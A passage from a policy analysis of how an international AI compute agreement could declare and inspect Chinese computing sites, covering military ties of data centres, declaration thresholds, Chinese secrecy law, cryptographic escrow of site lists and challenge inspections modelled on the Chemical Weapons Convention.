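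The government has made more progress on monitoring computing capacity than on sharing it. A test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory monitors 1.37 million petaFLOPS of AI computing capacity (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second), about 72 per cent of the national total, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). The platform collects data on where the capacity is and how heavily customers use it. But a product manager at China Mobile told the newspaper that how to schedule jobs, and whether one authority should do it, still had to be worked out.

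The monitoring could help an inspectorate, because officials in Shenzhen can already see how busy most of the country's AI computing centres are. But load figures, like power meter readings, don't identify the user. The accounts that a scheduling platform needs for billing would be more useful. People's Daily mentions hospitals and start-ups as users but not the armed forces, though the Communist Party's newspaper could be expected to leave them out even if they were users.

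Pooling also makes any finding about who uses a centre go out of date sooner. A centre that had only civilian customers in March could receive a military job in April without anyone signing a new lease.

### The Strider and SCSP study

The most widely applicable figures on military ties come from *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a private intelligence firm, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in AI. Strider and SCSP report that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, and that 88 of 856 organisations involved had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions.

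The figure of 250 comes from an analyst at a Chinese consultancy affiliated with the industry ministry. Strider found 207 centres, of which 106 were at least partly operating. The other 101 had only been announced, so they had no racks for anyone to use. Strider searched for sites that Chinese sources call "intelligent computing centres" or "supercomputing centres", so its list includes both halls built for AI and halls built largely for scientific simulation.

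Strider then identified 318 organisations with a direct role in the centres as owners, operators or suppliers of AI technology: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. It added the companies' 602 immediate parents, some of which were presumably already among the 318, for a total of 856. The 88 organisations with ties are 10.3 per cent of the 856. Strider and SCSP do not say how many of the 88 have a direct role in a centre and how many are only the parent of a company that does.

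They also use a broad definition of a tie. Of the 88 organisations, 59 are registered suppliers to the PLA or carry the American label "Chinese military company", and 53 have links to the arms industry, such as sales to a state-owned weapons group. Strider also counts an organisation if it is an owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer of a firm on an American restriction list, and 29 met this test. These groups overlap. Read literally, the last test would include anyone who buys chips from Huawei, which is on the Entity List. Since only 29 organisations met it, Strider must have applied it more narrowly, but it does not explain how in the published text.

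American listing decisions alone can change the count. The United States added Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list a year after the study because of their affiliations with civilian bodies. Anyone repeating the study today would have to count the two companies as tied if they appear among the participants, even if nothing in their data halls had changed.

Strider's data on research are more specific. Of the 318 direct participants, 25 had worked on AI research with a PLA-affiliated institute since 2017. In 2025, for example, China Telecom published work with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on deep reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error. A joint paper is good evidence that people worked together, though it may not show whose computers they used. The label "PLA-affiliated" is still loose, since Strider and SCSP apply it to Tsinghua and Zhejiang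 universities, two of China's leading general universities.

Readers can't easily check individual ties, because Strider relied partly on its own proprietary data and left the source notes out of the published version, offering them by email. Both organisations also had an interest in the subject. They recommend tighter American restrictions and advise companies to map their links to the Chinese military, which is the sort of information an intelligence firm sells. The ties may still be real, but a negotiator could not expect to defend the figure of 88 to a Chinese delegation entry by entry.

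Two case studies come closer to showing who uses the centres. One covers the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which two state-owned companies and Huawei set up with about $1.5 billion. The centre advertises "smart military" services that include drone development and the analysis of combat data. This is better evidence of military use than a shareholding, since the operator is inviting military customers, but it doesn't establish that any have used the centre, or which of its machines they used.

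The evidence on the Hainan Subsea Intelligent Computing Center is weaker. One of its backers, Sinnet, is a registered PLA supplier, and another, Highlander, has been under American sanctions since 2022. Strider and SCSP describe only one use of the centre's machines, which is running chat assistants based on DeepSeek's models.

### From ties to centres: an illustration

Converting Strider's percentage into a share of centres requires assumptions that may not hold. If every centre had five participants, each with an independent 10.3 per cent chance of a military or related tie, the chance that none of the five had a tie would be 0.897⁵, or about 0.58. About 42 per cent of centres would then have at least one participant with a tie.

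These assumptions are only illustrative, and the weakest is that the five participants at each centre are independent of one another. Companies with military business tend to work together, as Highlander and Sinnet do in Hainan. Five participants at each of 207 centres makes 1,035 places, of which organisations with military ties would fill about 107. If these organisations always took part in pairs, they would be present at no more than 53 centres, or 26 per cent.

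Correcting other errors would raise the figure. A large supplier such as Huawei or China Telecom may take part in dozens of centres but counts only once among the 856 organisations. If organisations with ties filled 20 per cent of the places instead of 10.3 per cent, and each place were filled independently, about 67 per cent of centres would have at least one such organisation.

Whatever the right figure is, treating it as the share of centres that do military work would greatly overstate that share, because a company that sells radios to the navy can also install servers for a city's hospitals. If, hypothetically, only one in ten of the centres with such a participant had ever run a military job, the 42 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent.

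Strider's method could also miss military work, because it counted owners, operators and technology suppliers but not customers. If a PLA unit rented a hundred chips from a centre with no other military ties, the figure of 88 would not change.

### The supercomputing centres

The national supercomputing centres have a longer record of military involvement than the newer AI halls. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-1A, ranked the world's fastest computer in November 2010, at the Tianjin centre. The university's Tianhe-2, at the Guangzhou centre, took first place in 2013. Both machines used American processors and ran jobs for civilian scientists.

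In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. It said the university had used American parts to build the Tianhe machines, and that it believed the machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities".

In April 2021 the department added four more centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip organisations. The additions went beyond the university's sites, since a different group designed Wuxi's Sunway TaihuLight. The department gave the same reason for all seven, which was that they were involved in building supercomputers for China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Because of the "and/or", a reader can't tell which of these applied to which centre.

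Both decisions concerned what the computers were for, so they are more useful to an inspector than a listing based on a company's affiliation with a ministry. But the department published no records of the jobs the computers ran, and each entry covers a whole centre, including oceanographers and drug researchers as well as any weapons designers.

A stolen archive may contain the missing detail on who uses the Tianjin centre. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* reports that a hacker offered more than 10 petabytes of data for sale and that experts believe it came from the centre, which has over 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. According to TechRadar's *FlamingChina hacker claims to have stolen over 10 petabytes*, the hacker named the National University of Defense Technology among the data's owners, along with the state's main military aircraft maker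 and its civilian airliner maker. Posted samples ranged from military research to bioinformatics.

No one has verified the breach. If the files are genuine, they would show actual military and civilian jobs on the same centre's machines, which no shareholding or procurement notice can do. They would also show that the word "military" is a poor guide to the centre's work as a whole unless someone can establish how much of the computing each client used.

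PLA units have also sought supercomputer time through open tenders. CSET found a July 2024 request for 10 million core-hours (a core is one of the calculating units on a processor). About 160 processors with 64 cores each could supply that in six weeks. The unit also wanted access to Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Most of the PLA chip requests that CSET examined were for equipment to install on the buyer's premises, and only a few were for cloud computing.

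Simulating an airflow or an explosion usually requires more precise arithmetic than training a language model, and the older supercomputers are better suited to simulation. Some centres have since added AI chips, but the sites with the best-documented military use are probably not where a Chinese company would train a frontier model.

### Defence universities as tenants

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft and missiles. It belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that answer to the industry ministry rather than the PLA. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s, among Nvidia's most capable chips, through a local supplier, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. AFP's *Chinese university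 bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the cybersecurity school had bought two more in September.

The university's rented chips matter more for inspections than the chips on its campus, because those are at a known address. In January the cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s in April to simulate structures and fluid flow. Reuters found little in the records about where the rented servers were. A commercial data centre may therefore be renting servers to a defence university, and its other customers would have no reason to know.

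The price suggests an ordinary commercial deal. Each of the January contracts cost about 441,000 yuan, or roughly 11 yuan per chip-hour if the servers were available around the clock. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences found a supplier offering H800 chips, a somewhat older Nvidia model, at a similar price of 10 yuan per chip-hour.

Other reviews found similar demand elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified seven military-linked universities that sought H200s. It used a stricter test for military ties than Strider did, counting joint research, technology transfer or an American listing but excluding universities that had only hosted PLA visits or helped with recruitment. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutions bought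 at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often as part of larger orders. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, an analysis of over 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025 found 540 requests for specific chip models, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was "silly" to think China's military would rely on a few dozen second-hand chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, replied in effect that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt an open-weight model for weapons or cyber operations. The two are talking about different amounts of work. Northwestern Polytechnical's 20 H200s, whether bought or rented, are less than a tenth of one per cent of the 29,000 chips in the illustrative frontier run. That is too few to threaten a limit on such runs, but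 eight of them in a rack are enough to give a host a military reason to close that part of a hall to inspectors.

### The records that would settle it

An investigator trying to establish who uses a particular centre would want several kinds of record, and foreigners can see only some of them.

| Record | What it would show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Who owns the operator | Yes, but some owners sit behind funds or abroad |
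| Project approval | Who ordered the hall, and sometimes its equipment | Partly |
| Tender or award notice | That a public body sought or bought computing | Partly; secret purchases don't appear |
| Lease or customer contract | Who may use which machines | Rarely |
| Job log and bill | Which account used how many chips, and when | No |
| Grant or subsidy file | Who paid for the work and why | The rules often are, the files seldom |
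| Staff clearance | Who may handle military secrets | No |

Government ownership can be hard to trace even with the company register. *Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a firm that traces Chinese shareholdings, found no government body among the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot AI's Beijing company. When it traced the funds on the register back to their investors, it found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1 per cent. Strider's search for parent companies went up only one level. Government shareholders also may not use the company's chips, and the pension fund with the largest of these stakes is unlikely to be running jobs on them.

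Local project files can reveal much more. For *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 project approvals in Xinjiang for the phrase "data centre". She found that China Telecom's branch there runs at least four data centres, has contracts with a sanctioned paramilitary organisation and serves bodies that count as military or intelligence agencies. One school's contract for a surveillance system listed the equipment down to the model of graphics card. Kondi warns against generalising from her cases, and Xinjiang's security forces are unusually large customers. But her method could link named customers to named operators in other provinces if their files are as detailed.

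Public records can also disappear, and researchers who haven't saved copies can lose the evidence. When AFP checked in November, the two notices of Northwestern Polytechnical's H200 purchases were no longer accessible on the university's website.

Leases will probably become less informative as well. Strider and SCSP describe Chinese policies that encourage computing centres to replace long leases with pay-as-you-go access, which helps small developers. A customer that rents 500 chips for nine days might then appear only in the job log and the bill. A typical log records the account, the number of processors and the start and end times, but not the purpose of the job. The account may also belong to a little-known reseller like the ones that supply Northwestern Polytechnical.

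Funding records could fill that gap. Shanghai, for example, pays 10 per cent of the rent for companies that train large models on computers in the city, so its government should have files showing which companies use which sites. A PLA research grant would be better evidence of military work, but the PLA has little reason to publish one. Staff clearances are less conclusive, because an engineer cleared for a secret project may spend most of the week on civilian work.

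An investigator would need to combine these records to trace a single job. The log would identify the account, the contract would link the account to a reseller, the reseller's invoice would show which university was the customer, and the grant file would show whether the army had paid. Four organisations might hold these records, and any of them could refuse under Chinese secrecy law to give its records to a foreigner.

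## Drawing up the list of sites to be declared

Outsiders can see so few of these records that an agreement would have to oblige the Chinese government to supply some of them. Negotiators would need to settle which sites go on the list, what each entry includes and who may read it. No governments have negotiated such terms, but researchers have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out, article by article, a possible treaty led by the United States and China. Its limits on training are very strict because it is meant to stop anyone building AI far more capable than humans, but a milder agreement could use the same clauses on declarations.

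### Chips, power or training runs

An agreement that limits training runs could add a site to the list once it hosts a run above a certain size. But a newly opened data hall has hosted no runs, so it would stay off the list until its owner reported one, and an owner planning a banned run wouldn't report it. Researchers also disagree about the size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set a number, with the ban starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

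Electric power is easier to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit. But many buildings use that much power without training AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese sites. Most of these data centres do ordinary web and storage work. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

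Scher and colleagues therefore count chips. Their draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other chips count in proportion to their speed, so the rule works for Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast cables link them, or if they work together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, its threshold for a ban.

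The only comparable American rule, a 2023 executive order, had a far higher threshold. It required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the order showed that such reporting is practical, but that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act included an independent way to check the reported figures.

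A declaration threshold of 10,000 chips would cover the illustrative frontier hall, which has 29,000, and keep the list short. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large run. Six such sites would match the illustrative hall's chip count without appearing on the list. Such runs are harder to organise than runs on one campus, but a government secretly breaking an agreement might accept the resulting delay.

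One compromise is to declare the largest sites first. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could list sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They acknowledge that this would give a cheating state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

### Who files, and what an entry states

Each government that signs the treaty would file its own list. It would have to get the information from whoever runs the computers, since landlords and customers may not have it. In China, the industry ministry could collect reports from companies and local governments. The PLA's own sites would have to be reported separately through the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the armed forces.

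In the draft treaty, an entry includes the site's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It doesn't include the tenants' names or what they use the chips for. An inspector would learn from such a list what a site could do, and the list would still be accurate after a tenant's nine-day rental had ended.

States would also need to make a second kind of declaration, covering how the chips have been used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want states to report uses of thousands of chips over several months, preferably by methods that keep the code and data confidential. An inspectorate could then check whether the reported jobs account for all the time the chips were available. The illustrative hall has about 63 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its reported jobs total 58 million,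 the missing 5 million could supply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run. The host might say those hours went to secret army work.

The draft would give states 120 days to file the first register and require them to update it at least every 90 days. If an owner filled a new hall with AI chips the day after a filing, the illustrative 100-day training run could be nine tenths complete before the next update had to list the hall. The draft closes most of this gap by requiring 14 days' notice, and approval, before anyone moves AI chips.

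The register would go to a joint technical body, and the United States and China would run its governing council. The US government would therefore see the register, and it is the government Beijing most wants to keep such information from.

### Listing by owner, by use or by size

A chip-count threshold sets how big a site must be to be considered for declaration, but negotiators might still want to leave out some sites above it. Under an owner rule, a state lists civilian-owned sites and omits those that belong to its armed forces. Under a use rule, it lists sites that do civilian work and omits those that do military work. Under a size rule, it lists every site above the threshold, whoever owns or uses it.

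The table applies the three rules to five invented sites, with capacities in H100-equivalents.

| Invented site | Owner rule | Use rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer's cluster: 30,000 chips, no military customers | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cloud region: 50,000 chips in one hall, of which a missile institute rents 400; the owner is on the 1260H list | Disputed | Disputed | Listed |
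| National supercomputing centre: 12,000 AI chips; a city owns it and a PLA university built its older machines | Disputed | Disputed | Listed |
| University laboratory: 200 chips; a civilian ministry runs the university and the army pays for half the work | Disputed | Disputed | Listed with a trigger of 16 chips, omitted with 10,000 |
| Rented capacity abroad: 20,000 chips in Malaysia with a Malaysian owner and a Chinese developer as sole tenant | On Malaysia's list, not China's | Disputed between the two countries | On Malaysia's list, if Malaysia has signed |

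Only the developer's cluster gets the same clear answer under all three rules. The next three sites are disputed mainly because military-civil fusion gives them mixed ownership and shared use, which makes them hard to classify as "civilian" or "military".

A treaty that exempted sites with military owners could backfire on Washington. In the case of the cloud region, Beijing could cite the 1260H list and leave Alibaba's halls out of its declaration. American negotiators would then have to argue that the company is civilian for the purposes of the treaty, after their government had told an American court the opposite. Beijing could also remove a hall from the declaration by transferring it to a PLA university. For the supercomputing centre and the laboratory, the two governments would argue over whether a city or a ministry counts as a civilian owner when the PLA supplies the machines or pays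 for the work.

The use rule has a different weakness, because somebody has to decide how much military use is enough to exempt a site. The missile institute rents 0.8 per cent of the chips in the cloud hall. If any military use exempts a site, a government can exempt any hall by renting a few racks to the army. If any civilian use means a site must be declared, the list will include the institute's 400 chips, which the rule was meant to leave out. A treaty could divide the hall rack by rack, but the cloud company can move a job from one rack to another in minutes, and only its own logs would record the move.

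Under the size rule, the governments would argue about facts that an inspector can check, and would not have to decide what kind of company Alibaba is. An inspector can count the chips in a hall and follow the cables to see whether two neighbouring halls form one cluster.

A list that ignores owner and use would include the large computing halls of both the PLA and the Pentagon. Both governments have good reason to object, and states have preferred other ways of drawing the line before, as when India sorted its reactors into civilian and military ones. But listing a site need not give inspectors the right to enter it. A state could declare only the location and chip count of a military hall, and the treaty could set separate terms for visits. The other side would then at least know that the hall exists, which it would not learn under a rule based on owner or use.

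A size threshold doesn't settle who must declare the rented hall in Malaysia. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction, so China would not have to declare the hall, and if Malaysia had not signed the treaty, no state would. A treaty could require states to report large blocks of capacity that their companies rent abroad, or it could stop companies from renting in countries outside the agreement.

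### Chemical plants as a precedent

China already declares dual-use chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, based on how much of a chemical they handle. The convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets factories make chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. A state must declare any plant that made, processed or consumed more than one tonne of it in any of the previous three years. For phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War, the threshold is 30 tonnes of production a year.

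These thresholds apply equally to a private paint company and a state-owned arms group. A plant that exceeds them goes on the list whatever the purpose of its work, which matters only for deciding whether the work is legal. A size rule for AI would likewise list facilities by size and treat the legality of their work as a separate question.

Each year, governments report the plants' names, owners, addresses and main activities to the convention's organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the plants. For phosgene and similar chemicals, governments give amounts only as ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. An AI register could likewise give a site's chip count as a range, such as 10,000 to 30,000, which would protect some commercial information while showing whether the site could support a frontier training run.

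China's 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, issued before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, require companies to report to the authorities. The office that files China's declarations is now part of the industry ministry. China was also among the states that declared former chemical weapons plants, of which Scher and colleagues count 97 worldwide. The Chinese government has therefore disclosed military sites to an international body, as well as commercial sites that its secrecy laws might have covered.

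The comparison is weaker in other respects. China was disclosing a weapons programme it said it had ended, whereas the PLA's use of AI is growing. A computing hall can also switch from weather forecasts to missile design overnight, while a chemical plant needs different pipes and vessels to change its product. Decades of declarations have not settled American doubts about the purpose of Chinese research. The US State Department says it can't certify China's compliance with the convention, because of Chinese work on toxins and drugs that could have military uses.

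### What Chinese law allows

Four Chinese laws could obstruct an AI register. The broadest is the State Secrets Law, whose latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. The revision keeps the original definition of a state secret, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines it as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that, for a certain period, only certain people may know.

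Article 13 of the revised law lists defence, economic development, and science and technology among the fields in which state secrets can arise, so information about a large AI site could be secret on several grounds. The revision also requires public bodies to protect data that become a state secret when combined. A national table of data centre addresses and chip counts could therefore be secret even if each address were public.

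But officials decide whether a matter is secret, and they can also allow a foreign body to receive it. For civilian sites, much of the detail is in regulations that the State Council could amend without going to the legislature. Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) reports that it issued them in July 2024. The Central Military Commission sets the scope of military secrets under the 2010 text of the law, which the Asia Society hosts in English, and the 2024 law leaves that power in place.

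A register could remain confidential even if nobody classified it as a state secret. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that Chinese officials must also protect "work secrets", a separate category that mainly concerns government bodies. An official would need explicit authority to give the register to inspectors.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies, other organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval (English text in China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would be such a body. The article also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with the treaties China has joined, so an agreement could provide the legal basis for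 approval. Under Article 54, the Central Military Commission sets the rules for military data.

Of the four laws, the Counter-Espionage Law is the most frightening for individuals. Since the law was revised in 2023, Article 4 has applied to people who illegally give foreign organisations documents or data "related to national security and interests", as well as state secrets. An engineer who answered an inspector's question about the chips in a hall might fear prosecution even if nobody had classified the answer. Because the article covers only illegal disclosure, an implementing law could remove the danger by stating what staff may disclose and to whom.

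The law on military installations bears most directly on mixed-use sites. Article 2 of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国军事设施保护法* (2021) defines these installations as buildings, grounds and equipment that the state uses directly for military purposes, including military information infrastructure. Because equipment counts, the army's servers in a commercial data hall might qualify even though the hall does not. An army-funded project on a university's machines is a harder case, because the state may not be using them "directly". Where the military has declared a restricted zone, outsiders also need its permission to photograph, survey or describe the site, which would rule out an ordinary site diagram.

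A treaty could deal with all four laws if China's leaders wanted it to. Chinese law requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify treaties whose terms differ from existing statutes. The committee also passed the latest versions of the secrecy and installations laws, so it could amend them or pass an implementing law alongside the treaty. The United States passed an implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998.

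Under China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests, so a later government would have a legal argument for leaving a site off the list. The military would also have a say in the list from the start. According to NPC Observer's *Military Installations Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, two offices of the Central Military Commission drafted the 2021 revision, and the commission submitted it jointly with the State Council. A civilian ministry could promise to list Alibaba's data halls, but probably not the military's. Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission and leads the party, could settle the matter if he thought the agreement worth it.

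### The fear of a target list

Even with full legal power to file the register, the Chinese government might refuse, because a table of the country's largest computing sites, with coordinates and connections, would help an enemy plan missile strikes or sabotage. The draft treaty does little to ease that fear. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into declared sites partly because such sites are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and their draft provides for disabling them if a state persists in breaking the agreement.

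A more everyday worry is that declarations could lead to sanctions. If the register named tenants, Washington could look for defence universities among them and add their cloud suppliers to the Entity List. Even without tenants' names, Nvidia could use serial numbers to trace a restricted chip in a Xi'an server room to its first buyer, and investigators could follow the resellers from there. A Chinese company that declared its sites honestly might therefore lose its supply of chips, which gives it a reason to conceal even sites that break no limit on training.

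Negotiators could bar governments from using declarations to impose sanctions, or offer an amnesty for chips already in China. Beijing would have trouble enforcing that rule, since American officials could say they had learned about a reseller some other way. An amnesty would be easier to check but would reward smuggling, and Congress might reject it.

Arms control agreements usually keep declarations from the public. In the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union arranged to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. The chemical weapons organisation also grades its files by secrecy, though other member governments can obtain the declarations. These arrangements protect a state against terrorists and business rivals, but not against the other signatory. The two Cold War governments accepted that, but each already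 had thousands of warheads and didn't depend on hiding every site to deter an attack.

**Staged disclosure.** A state could instead commit to a complete list and reveal it one site at a time. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a scheme for North Korea, which fears that a list of its nuclear sites would guide an American attack.

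The scheme uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, or find a second document that gives the same string. The government divides its map into a grid and writes an entry for every point, either describing a site or stating that there is none. It adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that an outsider can't test guesses about its contents. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single string remains, and sends only that string to the other side.

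To disclose one site later, the government hands over that entry and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final string. If the result matches the original string, the entry was in the original list, and the rest of the list stays hidden. If the other side suspects an undisclosed site, it names the coordinates and the government reveals the entry for that location. An entry marked "no site" would lead to a special inspection, so leaving a site out is risky from the first day.

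Philippe and colleagues' grid for North Korea has 151,200 points, a little over a mile apart, and 18 levels of hashing. A grid for China with the same spacing would need roughly 8 million points and 24 levels. Proving that one site was on the list would take 24 hashes, or less than a kilobyte of data.

Computing sites change more often than a frozen nuclear arsenal, so one sealed list would soon be out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes adding a new sealed record each time a warhead is moved or repaired, with a mathematical proof that the change complies with the treaty. The other side can later ask to see particular fields, such as the location, in records it chooses. Chip owners could seal a record of each transfer in the same way, and an inspector could check one chip's serial number without learning the others.

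Speed is a harder problem. North Korea could take years to open its list because the weapons would sit in storage in the meantime. A large computing hall can finish a banned run in about three months, so a list that opened over several years would reveal some halls only after they had finished one. A negotiator would therefore want the largest sites disclosed immediately and could let the smaller ones wait.

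China would lose least by disclosing its largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. In one test they cite, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images missed only sites below that level. The illustrative frontier hall would draw 40 megawatts, so American intelligence agencies probably know its location already. Declaring it would add little to a target list except the number and arrangement of its chips.

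Declaring a small site would reveal more than declaring a large one, because small sites are harder to identify by satellite. At 1,000 H100s, a site's cooling plant looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If China had to declare every site with at least 16 chips, the list would include many such places, some of them belonging to the PLA, and Beijing would reveal locations that no satellite had found. If the threshold were 10,000 chips and the list left out tenants' names, most entries would describe buildings that foreign governments can already see.

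## Inspecting a site that may also do military work

Once a government has filed its register, inspectors can visit the sites. No inspectorate for AI sites exists, so this section uses a hypothetical visit to the mixed-use hall described earlier, which has 28,000 chips for the company's language model and 1,000 for the university laboratory's army-funded project. Most of the rules for the visit come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which sets out how inspectors enter a site that may hold military secrets.

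### China's record as a host

The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes routine visits to declared facilities and can also make challenge inspections. A member government can request a challenge inspection at a site in another member's territory where it suspects a breach. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the site can be any facility, declared or undeclared.

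China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. Most of the rest probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War, since OPCW (2024) counted 168 such inspections. Beijing treats the record as a credit to the country. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, China (2025) cited more than 500 industry inspections and its large share of the organisation's budget.

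Chinese officials and companies have therefore shown that they can receive foreign inspectors year after year. But most of the visits were to civilian plants, and the inspections of abandoned weapons put pressure on Japan, not on the PLA, so neither is much like asking to see the server racks of a PLA project.

Even routine inspections have caused a dispute. In July 2022, while still working to resume industry inspections under its Covid controls, China rejected criticism from the OPCW's Director-General and asked his staff to respect those controls (China, 2022). A delay of several months would matter more at a large computing hall, which can finish a banned training run in that time, than at a chemical plant, which may look much the same afterwards.

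No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules for entering a suspected military site are untested. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls such an inspection "uncharted territory". Governments are probably reluctant partly because a request amounts to a public accusation, which would embarrass the accuser if the inspectors found nothing. The OPCW must still stay prepared for an inspection and report its readiness to its members, most recently in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

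### Choosing the site

For a routine visit, the inspectorate could draw sites at random. Suppose that China has declared 60 sites and described 5 of them wrongly, and that inspectors visit 10 a year. The first of the 5 has a 50 in 60 chance of escaping a visit. If it escapes, the second has a 49 in 59 chance, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 0.39

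which leaves a chance of about 61 per cent of visiting at least one. For an undeclared site the chance is zero, because it can't come up in the draw. A government that suspected such a site, perhaps from satellite images or power records, would have to ask for a challenge inspection.

Visiting a wrongly described site helps only if the inspectors can see the error. If the host is allowed to close any room it calls military, and at 3 of the 5 wrongly described sites the error (a few thousand undeclared chips, say) is in such a room, the inspectors can find an error at only 2 sites. Their chance of visiting at least one of those is 31 per cent. The table is based on the assumptions that a new sample of sites is drawn each year and that inspectors notice every error they can see.

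| Wrongly described sites where a closed room hides the error | Chance of finding an error in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 5 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 of the 5 | 31% | 67% |
| All 5 | 0% | 0% |

A cheating government would try to bring about the case in the last row, so an unconditional right to close rooms would make random visits almost useless against fraud.

At this stage the host reveals little, since the register already names the site. In a challenge inspection the accuser risks more, because its request must include the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the host turns the team away at the airport, it breaks its promise to admit inspectors, but nobody learns what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could class such a refusal as a procedural violation. It could also create a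 presumption that the state had broken the main rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Notice and the opening talks

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. If the site is declared, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within another 24 hours and may spend up to 3 hours on a briefing before letting it in. Inspectors could therefore be inside about 39 hours after the first notice. At an undeclared site, the two sides may first argue about the boundary, and the host can delay access until 108 hours after the team's arrival.

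Thirty-nine hours is too short to remove thousands of chips discreetly. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the host has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. But an operator can stop a training run in minutes and send the model off-site by cable. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under three minutes. An employee could also carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, since the convention exempts people leaving the site from inspection.

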